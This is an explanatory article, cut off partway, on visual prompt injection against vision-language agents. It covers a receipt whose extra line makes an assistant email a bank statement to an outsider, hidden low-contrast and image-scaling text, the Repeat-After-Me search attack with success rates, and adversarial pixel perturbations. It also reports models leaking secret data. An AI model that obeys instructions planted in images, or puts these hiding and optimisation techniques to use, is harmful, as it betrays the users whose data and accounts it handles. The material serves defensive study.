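# Instructions hidden in images and contaminated context in multimodal AI agents

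## What does it mean for an image to give an agent instructions?

Visual prompt injection is an attack in which a third party puts instructions into an image, a screenshot or a rendered web page, and an AI agent working for somebody else reads and follows them. Such an agent is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, including commands to tools. Software called the harness makes the model an agent by running it in a loop, in which the model observes, chooses an action through a tool, observes the result and chooses again. The harness builds the model's input, parses its output and carries out its actions. The model's context is everything it receives when it produces its next output, usually including earlier turns and earlier images.

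An instruction in an image can affect what an agent does both immediately and much later, because the image stays in the agent's context. The later effect is a form of context contamination, which can be accidental or deliberate.

### A receipt with one line too many

Suppose that a user photographs a café receipt and asks an assistant for the total. The assistant also has an email tool, which can search the user's mailbox and send messages. The receipt lists the usual items and a total of £23.40. Below them somebody has printed an extra line, directing whatever software reads the receipt to find the user's latest bank statement and forward it to an outside address. If the attack works, the run goes like this:

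| Step | What enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions and a description of the email tool | The developer |
| 2 | The question about the total | The user |
| 3 | The picture: items, total and the extra line | The café, and whoever added the line |
| 4 | A command to search the mailbox for a bank statement | The model |
| 5 | The bank statement | The bank, by way of the email tool |
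| 6 | A command to send the statement to the outside address | The model |
| 7 | A confirmation that the message has gone | The email tool |
| 8 | The answer, £23.40 | The model |

Steps 1 to 3 are ordinary. The harness of *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), a search agent that works with images, also puts a description of every tool into the context, and the model calls a tool by writing its name and arguments as text. In one worked example, the model receives a skewed photograph of an invoice and calls a tool to straighten it. *SCAD* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, uses a similar order. The user's text comes first, followed by a short label and the image, and the harness then appends each tool result.

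The run goes wrong at step 4, where the model should have written the total and stopped but instead wrote a command the user never asked for. The harness worked as designed when it carried out the command, because it was a well-formed call to a permitted tool and nothing in it recorded that the instruction came from a receipt. The final answer is correct, so a user who looks only at the chat has no reason to check the sent folder.

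Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, a detector of injections for agents that browse the web by screenshot, write one turn of the loop as

$$a_t = \pi(p, h_t, x_t)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt (the developer's and the user's instructions), $h_t$ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, $x_t$ is the current screenshot, $\pi$ is the model and $a_t$ is the action it chooses. The attacker replaces $x_t$ with an altered version $x'_t$, changes nothing else, and succeeds if the action departs from what the user intended. On the next turn the altered screenshot becomes part of the history, and it remains an input to every later action until the harness drops it.

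### How a picture joins the text

The language model inside a vision-language model works on a sequence of vectors, one for each token, where a text token is a word or a piece of one. An image must therefore be converted into vectors too. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's model does this. The model first resizes the image so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels. A vision encoder then cuts it into patches 14 pixels square and computes a vector of features for each. A small network merges every four neighbouring patches into one vector and projects it to the length of the text vectors. Each resulting vector is a visual token that covers 28 by 28 pixels of the resized image.

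A receipt photograph of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels therefore gives 80 × 80 = 6,400 patches, and after merging

$$\frac{1120}{28} \times \frac{1120}{28} = 40 \times 40 = 1600$$

visual tokens. A line of print that runs the full width of the picture and stands one cell high takes up 40 of them.

Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide to image input for its Claude models, gives the same 28-pixel cell size, with partial cells rounded up. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 visual tokens per image, so the receipt goes in at full size. Older models accept only 1,568, so the service shrinks the image first (a square one would come down to 39 × 39 = 1,521). Cell sizes also vary between models. *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well models read long texts rendered as images, reports that an 896-pixel square takes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL. OpenAI's *Image cost calculator*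 divides a 1,024-pixel square into 32 × 32 patches. These details matter to an attacker because shrinking an image can make small print illegible, including the attacker's own text as well as the café's.

The model places the visual tokens in its context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it in a summary of the Qwen design. It then draws on image and text together as it writes. The extra line on the receipt never exists as letters in the context, so a filter that searches the text for suspicious phrases won't find it. According to Anthropic, Claude also receives no metadata with an image, so it can't see any note of the image's origin stored in the file.

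### Why nothing marks off the instructions

Programmers have solved a similar problem in other software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by making the database engine treat whatever is in the field as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model computes a likely next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that computation separates instructions from data. He calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can induce to misuse its privileges, and doubts that anyone will ever remove the risk entirely.

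Developers label the parts of the sequence with role tags, special markers that show where the developer's instructions, the user's words and the output of tools begin and end. Training teaches models to give these three sources authority in that order. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the tags affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to tell which tag surrounded it. Then they took users' messages from 200 real conversations and put them inside tool tags. Despite the tool tags, the probes in four open models gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and "tool" at most 20 per cent.

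Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2 per cent for the injected commands that registered as least user-like to 70 per cent for the most user-like. They tested only text, so applying the result to words in a picture is an inference, though a natural one.

An uploaded receipt is in one respect a harder case than a web page. Anthropic's sample code for developers puts the image in the user's message, beside the question, so even a model that respected role tags perfectly would see any attacker's text in the image labeled as the user's. When an agent takes a screenshot itself, the image arrives in a tool result, so the text in it is at least correctly labeled as tool output.

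A model won't necessarily follow instructions printed in a picture. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found it difficult to override a user's explicit request with an image. They suggest that models may get less training in following instructions through images than through text. That resistance would be a result of training, though, and their own attack shows that an attacker can get past it.

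Better labels would not solve the problem either, because an agent should act on some of what it reads. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, and an agent that ignores all such statements will refuse legitimate refunds. They argue, informally, that any fixed rule must either block some legitimate requests or admit an attacker who supplies a false but plausible context. The café receipt is an easy case, since a note on it that service is not included may properly affect the agent's answer about the total, but nothing on it should affect what the agent does with the user's mailbox. An invoice that announces new bank details is a much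 harder case.

### Injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" was coined in 2022, when the attacker was usually the user. In direct prompt injection, users enter text that overrides the developer's instructions, for instance to make the application reveal them. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in material that the model will read while working for its user. They demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications they had built themselves.

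Greshake and colleagues' list of delivery routes has held up well. An attacker can plant a prompt on a page that a search will fetch, email it to an assistant that processes incoming mail, or trick users into pasting it in themselves, which is roughly what happens with the receipt. The attacker may aim to steal data, commit fraud, spread malware, distort summaries or make the service unusable. Greshake and colleagues also built an example with the prompt hidden in an image, and pointed out that an injection could persist if it caused a model to copy it into memory.

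People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), a software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", distinguishes the two in definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Injection exploits an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking tries to defeat the safety filters built into the model. A jailbreaker is a user who wants something the model's maker has ruled out, and the harm falls mostly on other people, whereas in indirect injection the user is the victim. Ye and colleagues use the terms differently, counting a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text imitates a more privileged source.

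The difference also affects how to interpret test results. Chen and colleagues point out that in a jailbreak, the user has already asked for the harmful thing, so the image doesn't have to override an honest request. A high success rate for jailbreak images is therefore weak evidence about cases like the receipt, where the user's request is honest.

### Contamination with and without an attacker

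Context contamination is the unwanted influence of an earlier input on later outputs, whether or not anyone intended it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with no attacker. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a technique for mapping complex data, and three turns later asked for code that used a different technique, t-SNE. The model carried over a distance setting from the old code, which caused a bug in the new code. When the earlier answer was removed from the context, the model wrote correct code.

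They call this context pollution. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) states it as an inequality that holds on average across tasks:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid U, A) < p(\text{correct} \mid U)$$

where $U$ stands for the user's messages so far and $A$ for the model's own earlier replies. Adding the replies lowers the chance of a correct answer, because an early misreading of the request stays in view even after the user has corrected it. Context contamination is the wider term, since it also covers what came in from outside, pictures included.

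How long an attacker's injection lasts seems to depend on its content. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports a small experiment, again with text, that planted a statement in a conversation, added unrelated turns and checked whether the statement still had an effect. Injected preferences and instructions still had an effect after ten turns in all 10 cases. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini consistently rejected a false claim about the capital of France, though some Qwen models did not. Preferences probably last longer because a model has stored knowledge that contradicts a false fact but none that contradicts a preference. If the agent saves the planted content to persistent memory and retrieves it in later sessions, the contamination becomes memory poisoning.

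### What the attacker has, and how tests keep score

A threat model describes what an attacker controls, knows and wants. Chen and colleagues set out a strict one for images. The attacker controls a single external image and cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions or the chat history. They can send images to the agent and observe its responses, but need no knowledge of the harness and may or may not know what the user will ask. The attacker wants the agent to do something specific and harmful, such as disclose private data or call a tool with arguments the attacker chose, so merely confusing the model does not count as a successful attack.

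Du and colleagues distinguish two degrees of control that an attacker can have on the web. A malicious seller on a shopping site can alter only the product pictures, whereas the owner of a malicious site controls the whole rendered page. Like the seller, whoever doctored the receipt controls only a picture, not what surrounds it.

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met within a stated number of attempts. It depends on how strictly success is defined. One misspelt argument can make a tool call fail, so if the injected task is to send an email, counting any mention of the task as a success will give a higher rate than counting only emails that are sent. The number of attempts can matter even more. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a rate of 5 per cent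 on one attempt becomes about 40 per cent over ten.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. The attacker can then compute an adversarial perturbation, a set of small pixel changes that push the model towards a chosen output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, as an outsider does with a commercial model. An attack that works on a model whose weights are known may not work on others. In tests by Chen and colleagues, two existing methods that compute an image on one model and try it on others scored 0 per cent on every model.

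In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the target or its defences respond. Somebody planning the receipt fraud could open an account with the same assistant and keep changing the extra line until one version worked. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested adaptive attacks on an email assistant, using text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, while a procedure that kept revising the claimed context succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore poor evidence that an assistant is safe from an attacker who can try again.

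## When does a model obey text it reads in an image?

### From labels to commands

In March 2021, OpenAI researchers reported that a handwritten label could make their model CLIP misidentify an object. CLIP classifies an image by scoring how well it matches each caption in a list and choosing the best match. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reproduces the best-known example, in which CLIP classified an apple with a paper note reading "iPod" as an iPod.

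*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studies units inside CLIP that respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a finance unit that responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Dollar signs written across a photograph of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI named these typographic attacks and noted that they require only pen and paper.

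CLIP may not have mistaken the apple for an iPod, since the picture contained both an apple and the word "iPod" and CLIP had to give a single answer. The note could only change a label, because CLIP took no instructions and had no tools. Newer models are still sensitive to text in images, though. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general property of current vision-language models, and cites SceneTAP, a system whose misleading signs still work after an attacker has printed and photographed them.

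By October 2023, GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, was following instructions in pictures. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collects three examples. An image made by Meet Patel contained typed text telling the model to ignore any request for a description and give a greeting instead. When he asked for a description, GPT-4V replied "Hello." Johann Rehberger drew a robot whose speech bubbles told the model to put a summary of the private conversation into a web address. GPT-4V did so, and when the chat window tried to load a picture from that address, the summary was recorded in the logs of Rehberger's server. Riley Goodside uploaded a square that looked blank but contained instructions in off-white text, and GPT-4V followed them by advertising a sale at a cosmetics shop.

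People tend to share the attempts that worked, so examples like these don't show how often the attack succeeds. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) found that text in an image replaced GPT-4V's task with the attacker's in 15.8 per cent of cases. They also found that the attack requires a model to be good at both recognising characters and following instructions, so improving a model can make it more vulnerable.

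### What has to go right for the attacker

An attacker who writes a plain instruction in an image needs the model to read the text, to take it as an instruction rather than as part of the picture's content, and to prefer it to the user's request. The chance of success is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{instruction} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{preferred} \mid \text{read, instruction})$$

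Suppose a model reads the text in an image 90 per cent of the time, treats what it reads as an instruction half the time, and follows that instruction over the user's request 10 per cent of the time. The attack then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.5 per cent of cases, even though the model usually reads the text. Many published success rates leave out one of these factors, which is the main reason they differ so much.

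Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (*Reading Between the Pixels*, 2026) mostly measured whether models could read harmful prompts in images and whether they refused them. They rendered 1,000 harmful prompts as black text on white, and the user's message told the model to follow the instructions in the image. The experiment therefore didn't test whether text in an image can override a benign request from the user. With 6-pixel type, GPT-4o complied with 0.3 per cent of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1.2 per cent. The rates rose until the type reached 10 to 12 pixels and then levelled off, presumably because the models could by then read all the text.

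Legible pictures still worked less well than typed text on two of the four models. GPT-4o complied with at most 7.7 per cent of the prompts as pictures and 35.6 per cent as typed text, and Claude with 21.6 and 46.6 per cent. The gap was much narrower for Mistral Large 3 and a small Qwen model. About a quarter of the prompts came from a method that computes odd strings of characters to break down a text model's refusals, and by the paper's own breakdown they account for more than half of GPT-4o's gap. There is no reason to expect such strings to work as pictures, so that part of the gap is not evidence that GPT-4o is generally less likely to obey text in images.

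In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions on ordinary photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo with no text from a user. When the instructions were large and brightly coloured, success rates for the twelve wordings ranged from 73 to 100 per cent. These rates are close to an upper limit because the model received no competing request.

The benchmark *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which the user's request competes with an instruction in an image. Each image shows a task in plain print, such as classifying a restaurant review as positive or negative, and the user asks the model to copy out the text. A model passes if its answer differs from the printed text by less than about a tenth of the characters. Two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, sometimes classified the review instead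 of copying it. They had plainly read the text, and the user's request was clear, so they failed because they followed the printed instruction instead of the user's.

Models varied a good deal on this. When Xiao and colleagues added these items to their other instruction-following questions, the overall score of MiMo-VL-7B fell from 71.4 to 64.7 per cent, while that of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell only from 74.6 to 74.5. The scores cover many other kinds of question, so they can rank models but don't measure how often each one obeys text in an image.

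The gap between reading hidden text and acting on it is widest in agents. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) put pictures with concealed text on web pages and recorded separately whether an agent noticed the text and whether it took a relevant action. An agent running Gemini 3 Flash noticed the text in 67.67 per cent of cases and acted in 4 per cent. An agent running GPT-4o noticed it in 30.33 per cent and acted in 3.67 per cent. The 4 per cent overstates the effect, because the Gemini agent also took such actions in 2.33 per cent of the baseline cases. If both rates are out of the benchmark's 300 cases, the Gemini agent acted 12 times, compared with 7 times in the baseline.

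### Text that a model can read and a person can miss

An attacker often wants the model to read text that the user won't notice. The simplest way is to use low contrast, as in Goodside's white square. A digital image stores each pixel as numbers, so letters that differ from their background by only a few levels still form a regular pattern in those numbers, even where a person sees a plain surface on screen.

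Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported this weakness in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* in October 2025. According to Search Engine Journal, a web page could contain text in colours that people can barely see, and when a user took a screenshot to ask about the page, Comet processed the text as commands. Comet's source code isn't public, so Brave inferred from the browser's behaviour that it was extracting the text with character recognition.

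Fading the text makes the attack less effective. When Nagaraja and colleagues blended their instructions into the photographs, the best result fell to 64 per cent, and a method that made the writing nearly imperceptible at normal size never exceeded 25 per cent. As before, the model received no competing request from a user.

Type small enough to escape the user's notice can also be too small for the model to read. The model can sometimes read text that the user can't, because a user may see a large photograph as a thumbnail on a phone while the model receives many more pixels. But in a model that gives each 28-pixel square one visual token, a line of 6-pixel type fills about a fifth of the square's height, and the vector for that square has to represent the letters along with everything around them. Nagaraja and colleagues found that even brightly coloured text failed at the smallest of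 five sizes, where none of 800 attempts succeeded.

Models can also read text that image-screening software misses. DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, announced a weakness of this kind in July and named it InkJect. The attacker puts an image containing written instructions in a public code repository, and a developer later asks a model to build something using that repository as a reference. DeepKeep found that skewed text got past scanners based on character recognition, while the models could still read it. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use.

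DeepKeep, which has a product to sell, names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible but gives no success rates. The mechanism is still plausible, because a scanner and a vision-language model are separate programs that fail on different inputs. Distortion can also weaken the attack. When Balakrishnan and colleagues rotated their pictures of text by 30 degrees, the attack's success rate against Mistral Large 3 fell from 74.5 to 37.7 per cent, although GPT-4o's low rate did not change.

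### Text that appears when software shrinks the image

Software often shrinks a large image before the model receives it, and an attacker can design the image so that writing appears only in the smaller version. This works through aliasing, the false pattern that results from taking too few samples of a detailed one. Aliasing also makes wagon wheels seem to turn backwards in films, because the camera takes too few frames to follow the spokes.

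The simplest way to shrink an image is nearest-neighbour reduction, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. To shrink an image by a factor of 4 in each direction, the software keeps one pixel from every 4 × 4 block. Programs differ in which pixel they keep. In the grid below, # marks a black pixel, and the software keeps the top-left pixel of each block.

```
Full size, 8 × 8         Reduced, 2 × 2

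# . . . . . . .          # .
. . . . . . . .          . #
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .
. . . . # . . .
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .
```

Only 2 of the 64 pixels in the full image are black, about 3 per cent, and a person would see two specks. Both lie where the software takes its samples, so half of the reduced image is black. The same thing happens at the size of a photograph. Software that reduces a receipt from 1,120 × 1,120 pixels to 280 × 280 keeps 78,400 of the 1,254,400 pixels. Whoever controls those pixels controls the whole image that the model receives, and can leave the other 94 per cent of the original unchanged.

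*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) states the attacker's problem in general form. Given a harmless source image $S$ and a target image $T$, find the smallest change $\Delta$ for which

$$\text{scale}(S + \Delta) = T$$

while $S + \Delta$ still looks like $S$. The attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the size of the result. The attack is possible because common scaling methods don't count all pixels equally. Bicubic scaling, for example, computes each new pixel from the 16 old ones nearest to the sampling point and gives some of them much more weight than others. Area scaling instead averages every pixel in a block. In the grid above, it would turn each block with a black speck into a very pale grey, 15/16 of the way to white, and the pattern would all but vanish.

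Researchers first used scaling attacks against image classifiers that accepted images of only one fixed size. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits applied them to prompt injection, making images that looked harmless at full size but showed instructions once a service had shrunk them. The images worked on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, an AI agent service. The firm first had to work out each system's scaling method by submitting test patterns and studying the distortions.

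In the main demonstration, a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which then sent data from the user's calendar to an outside email address. The attack also depended on the setup, which connected Gemini to Zapier, a service that links applications, and approved every tool call automatically. The user could not notice the text because the command line showed no preview. Another product, Vertex AI Studio, displayed the original image instead of the reduced one. Trail of Bits recommends that developers either avoid shrinking images or show users exactly what the model receives.

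The firm reported demonstrations but no success rates. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report a success rate of 84.5 per cent for a scaling attack that repeatedly adjusted the image based on the target's responses, compared with 32.1 per cent for fixed images.

The images in the study by Zhao and colleagues also reveal their text when shrunk, but they do so through texture rather than sampling. An image generator arranges the light and dark parts of a busy texture, such as foliage or woven cloth, so that letters stand out once the fine detail is gone. Area scaling therefore gives no protection, and in their tests the success rate was 67 per cent with it and 68 per cent without it. The effect weakens as the reduced image gets larger. On average, four commercial models reported the text from the reduced image but not from the 512-pixel original in 58.75 per cent of cases when the reduced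 image was 64 pixels square, 17.68 per cent at 128 pixels and 5.60 per cent at 336 pixels. Few services shrink an image to 64 pixels. The user's message in this test also asked what text was visible, so the rates measure only whether the models read the text, not whether they obeyed it.

### An image that asks for an output

Chen and colleagues designed Repeat-After-Me to meet all the conditions at once. They paired each of 100 scanned documents with an ordinary question about its content and a different harmful tool call. The developer's instructions allowed the model to use the tool only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attacker could add only one line of text to the image. An attack succeeded only if the model called the specified tool with exactly the specified arguments, in the format that the harness would execute. It did not count if the model only said it would make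 the call.

Four older methods scored only 0 to 18 per cent by this standard on the three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strongest of the four used a plain-language statement of the attacker's task, in the style of VPI-Bench, a test for agents that operate computers.

Repeat-After-Me prompts the model for a literal output instead of giving it a new task. Chen and colleagues suggest that this works because the model can produce the requested output and then answer the user's question, so it no longer has to choose between the image and the user. A search procedure then improves the wording. One language model proposes 32 variants of the line, the target responds to each, and another model scores the responses from 1 to 10. The best variant starts the next round, for up to 50 rounds. The search can also start from a library of wordings that worked before.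 The table gives success rates in per cent as these parts are added to the attack, for the three commercial models and three open ones, with the most vulnerable first.

| Model | Plain instruction | Literal output, one attempt | Starting from the library | With the full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 41 | 82 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24 | 78 | 85 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 32 | 75 | 85 |
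| InternVL3.5-38B | 1 | 29 | 51 | 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 47 |

Asking for a literal output raises the average from 8.7 to 31.7 per cent, but nearly all of that gain comes from Gemini and the open models. On GPT-5.5 the rate fell from 9 to 6 per cent. The search, rather than the request for a literal output, broke the two most resistant models. Some of the successful lines that Chen and colleagues print are also ordinary requests, one labelled as the user's own, so the literal output can't be the whole explanation. Text that passes for the user's words seems to help in images too, as it did in the role-tag experiments of Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell.

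Private information was easier to extract than an exact tool call. In a second test, the developer's instructions contained facts about an invented user and told the model not to reveal them. The attack obtained the chosen fact in 90 per cent of cases from Claude Opus 4.7 and 99 per cent from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker doesn't know the fact, so the image supplies only the beginning of a reply and the model completes it. Exact wording also matters less than in a tool call, since the model reveals a diagnosis however it phrases it.

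The line of text in these attacks is visible to anyone who looks at the document. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when it fades into the page:

| Model | Highest contrast | Near-invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 77% |

The models differed in the same way on text size. In 8-pixel type, the attack worked 7 per cent of the time on Claude and 5 per cent on GPT-5.5, but 76 per cent on Gemini. Hiding the text therefore often makes the attack less effective, though how much depends on the model. Some attackers don't need to hide the text, because an agent may open dozens of attachments on its own and nobody may look at them all. A user who photographs a receipt is more likely to look at it.

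The headline rates are for an attacker who can make many queries and knows what the user will ask. Fifty rounds of 32 variants come to 1,600 queries for a single case, and half of the successful attacks on Claude needed at least 17 rounds, or about 540 queries. When Chen and colleagues moved a finished line to a different document with a different question, the rate fell from 47 to 30 per cent on GPT-5.5 and from 85 to 56 per cent on Gemini. Lines developed against Claude worked on GPT-5.5 in 20 per cent of cases and on Gemini in 39 per cent. These lower rates are probably a better guide to what an attacker could achieve without testing on the real target, and they are still well above those of the older methods. With 100 cases per model, each rate could be off by up to about ten percentage points.

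The images also arrived in the user's turn, like an uploaded receipt, rather than in a tool result, like an agent's own screenshots. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker in tool results, which carry less authority, but they did not test this.

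## How can an image with no readable text steer a model?

An attacker who has a model's weights can steer it without text by computing an adversarial perturbation, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels of an ordinary picture. On the café receipt, the user would see only the usual items and total, perhaps with a little grain in the paper. Printing and photographing the receipt would probably destroy the pattern, so the attacker has to supply the image file itself, for instance as an email attachment.

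### What the attacker computes

The attacker picks a target output, such as a command to the email tool, and looks for the change to the image that makes the model most likely to produce it:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x+\delta,\ q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, written as a list of numbers, and $\delta$ is the list of changes, one for each number. The user's prompt is $q$, the target output is $y^*$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that output. The size of the largest change is $\|\delta\|_\infty$, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on it, so every number may change by up to $\epsilon$.

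A pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so they write the limit on changes as a fraction. A limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 on the original scale, so a value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128.

The target is a sequence of $L$ tokens, and its log-probability is a sum over them:

$$\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x+\delta,\ q) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x+\delta,\ q,\ y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1})$$

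Every step from the pixels to these probabilities is differentiable, so an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value would make the target more likely. The attacker shifts every value slightly in whichever direction helps, moves any that have passed the bound back within it, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. An image 224 pixels square has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose each had the same small effect $s$ per step on the target's log-probability. Moving all $n$ values eight steps in the direction that raises it would add $8sn$. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about $8s\sqrt{n}$. For this image, the computed pattern would have $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$ times the effect of the noise. Real models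 are not linear, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why a computed pattern can work where camera noise does nothing.

The attacker usually doesn't know the prompt $q$, so the standard approach is to sum the objective over many plausible prompts so that one image works with all of them. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) aims to find a single perturbed image that produces the same response to many different questions.

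### From a fixed sentence to a slanted answer

The idea of using perturbations to inject instructions goes back to *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023). They first tried simpler methods on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Adding the instruction to the picture as text did not work on these models. They also could not find an image whose vectors matched those of the written instruction, because the image encoder and the text embeddings came from different models and did not produce similar vectors. PandaGPT's encoder also compressed a whole image into a vector the size of one text token. So they optimised the image to make the model produce a chosen output, and got PandaGPT to give a phishing message and LLaVA to talk like a pirate while still discussing the picture. These were proofs of concept, with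 no limit on the size of the perturbation and no reported success rates.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) attacked a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, optimising each image over a public collection of about 52,000 instructions. In the first attack, the model had to reply with one exact sentence. In the second, it had to write a well-formed command that emailed the user's request to the attacker. They tested these two attacks on 1,000 other instructions. The third attack was meant to make the model answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

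| Bound | Range for a value of 120 | Fixed sentence | Emailed request | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/255 | 88–152 | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 104–136 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 112–128 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 116–124 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 118–122 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The success rate drops abruptly between 4/255 and 2/255. Changing what the model treats as true was much harder than making it recite a fixed sentence. The last column covers only 20 questions, so 5 per cent is a single answer. A search that added 32 computed text tokens to the user's request produced the fixed sentence 13.5 per cent of the time. Images did better, probably because a search can adjust a pixel value almost continuously but must swap one whole token for another.

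An attack is harder when the attacker controls only part of the screen, such as an advertisement. Bailey and colleagues confined the changes to a square patch, with no limit on how visible it was. A patch covering 7 per cent of the image made the model produce the fixed sentence 95 per cent of the time, but the email command only 4 per cent. When the patch could appear anywhere in the image, it had to cover about half the image for even the fixed sentence to work reliably.

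A fixed sentence also makes the attack easy to notice, because a user who asks about a share-price chart and receives an unrelated slogan will suspect something. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore required the answer to have a property that the attacker chose, such as a cheerful tone or a political slant, and still make sense as an answer about the picture. Given a perturbed chart, LLaVA described a steep fall in the price as a chance for investors to buy.

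To build such an image, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions about the picture and answer each one with the desired slant. They optimised the perturbation on 40 per cent of these pairs so that the model would give the slanted answers, then tested it on the rest. They targeted twelve properties of the answers on three open models. On LLaVA, the share of positive answers rose from 13 to 41 per cent, and the share that included the attacker's web address rose from 0 to 25 per cent. The share of negative answers rose only from 3 to 5 per cent. ChatGPT rated about 96 per cent of answers across the three models as relevant to the question and the picture.

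In some cases the image worked better than a text instruction. LLaVA responded in French 8 per cent of the time when asked to in text, and 31 per cent when given the perturbed image. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training LLaVA to describe images suppressed abilities that its underlying language model still had. Visual tokens are not restricted to the vectors of real words, so a perturbed image may trigger those abilities when words do not.

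These results needed pixel changes of up to 32/255, which an attentive viewer may notice. On MiniGPT-4, another of the three models, lowering the limit to 16/255 cut positive answers from 44 to 26 per cent. Saving the image as a JPEG cut them to 23 per cent, close to the 18 per cent for a clean picture, though a version with a visible patch still worked after compression.

### Aiming at a model without its weights

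All the attacks so far need the weights of the target. An attacker without them can use a stand-in, or surrogate. Many vision-language models use an image encoder from the CLIP family or something similar, and several such encoders are public. The attacker can ignore the language model and make the picture resemble a different one in the eyes of the encoder:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\ f(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

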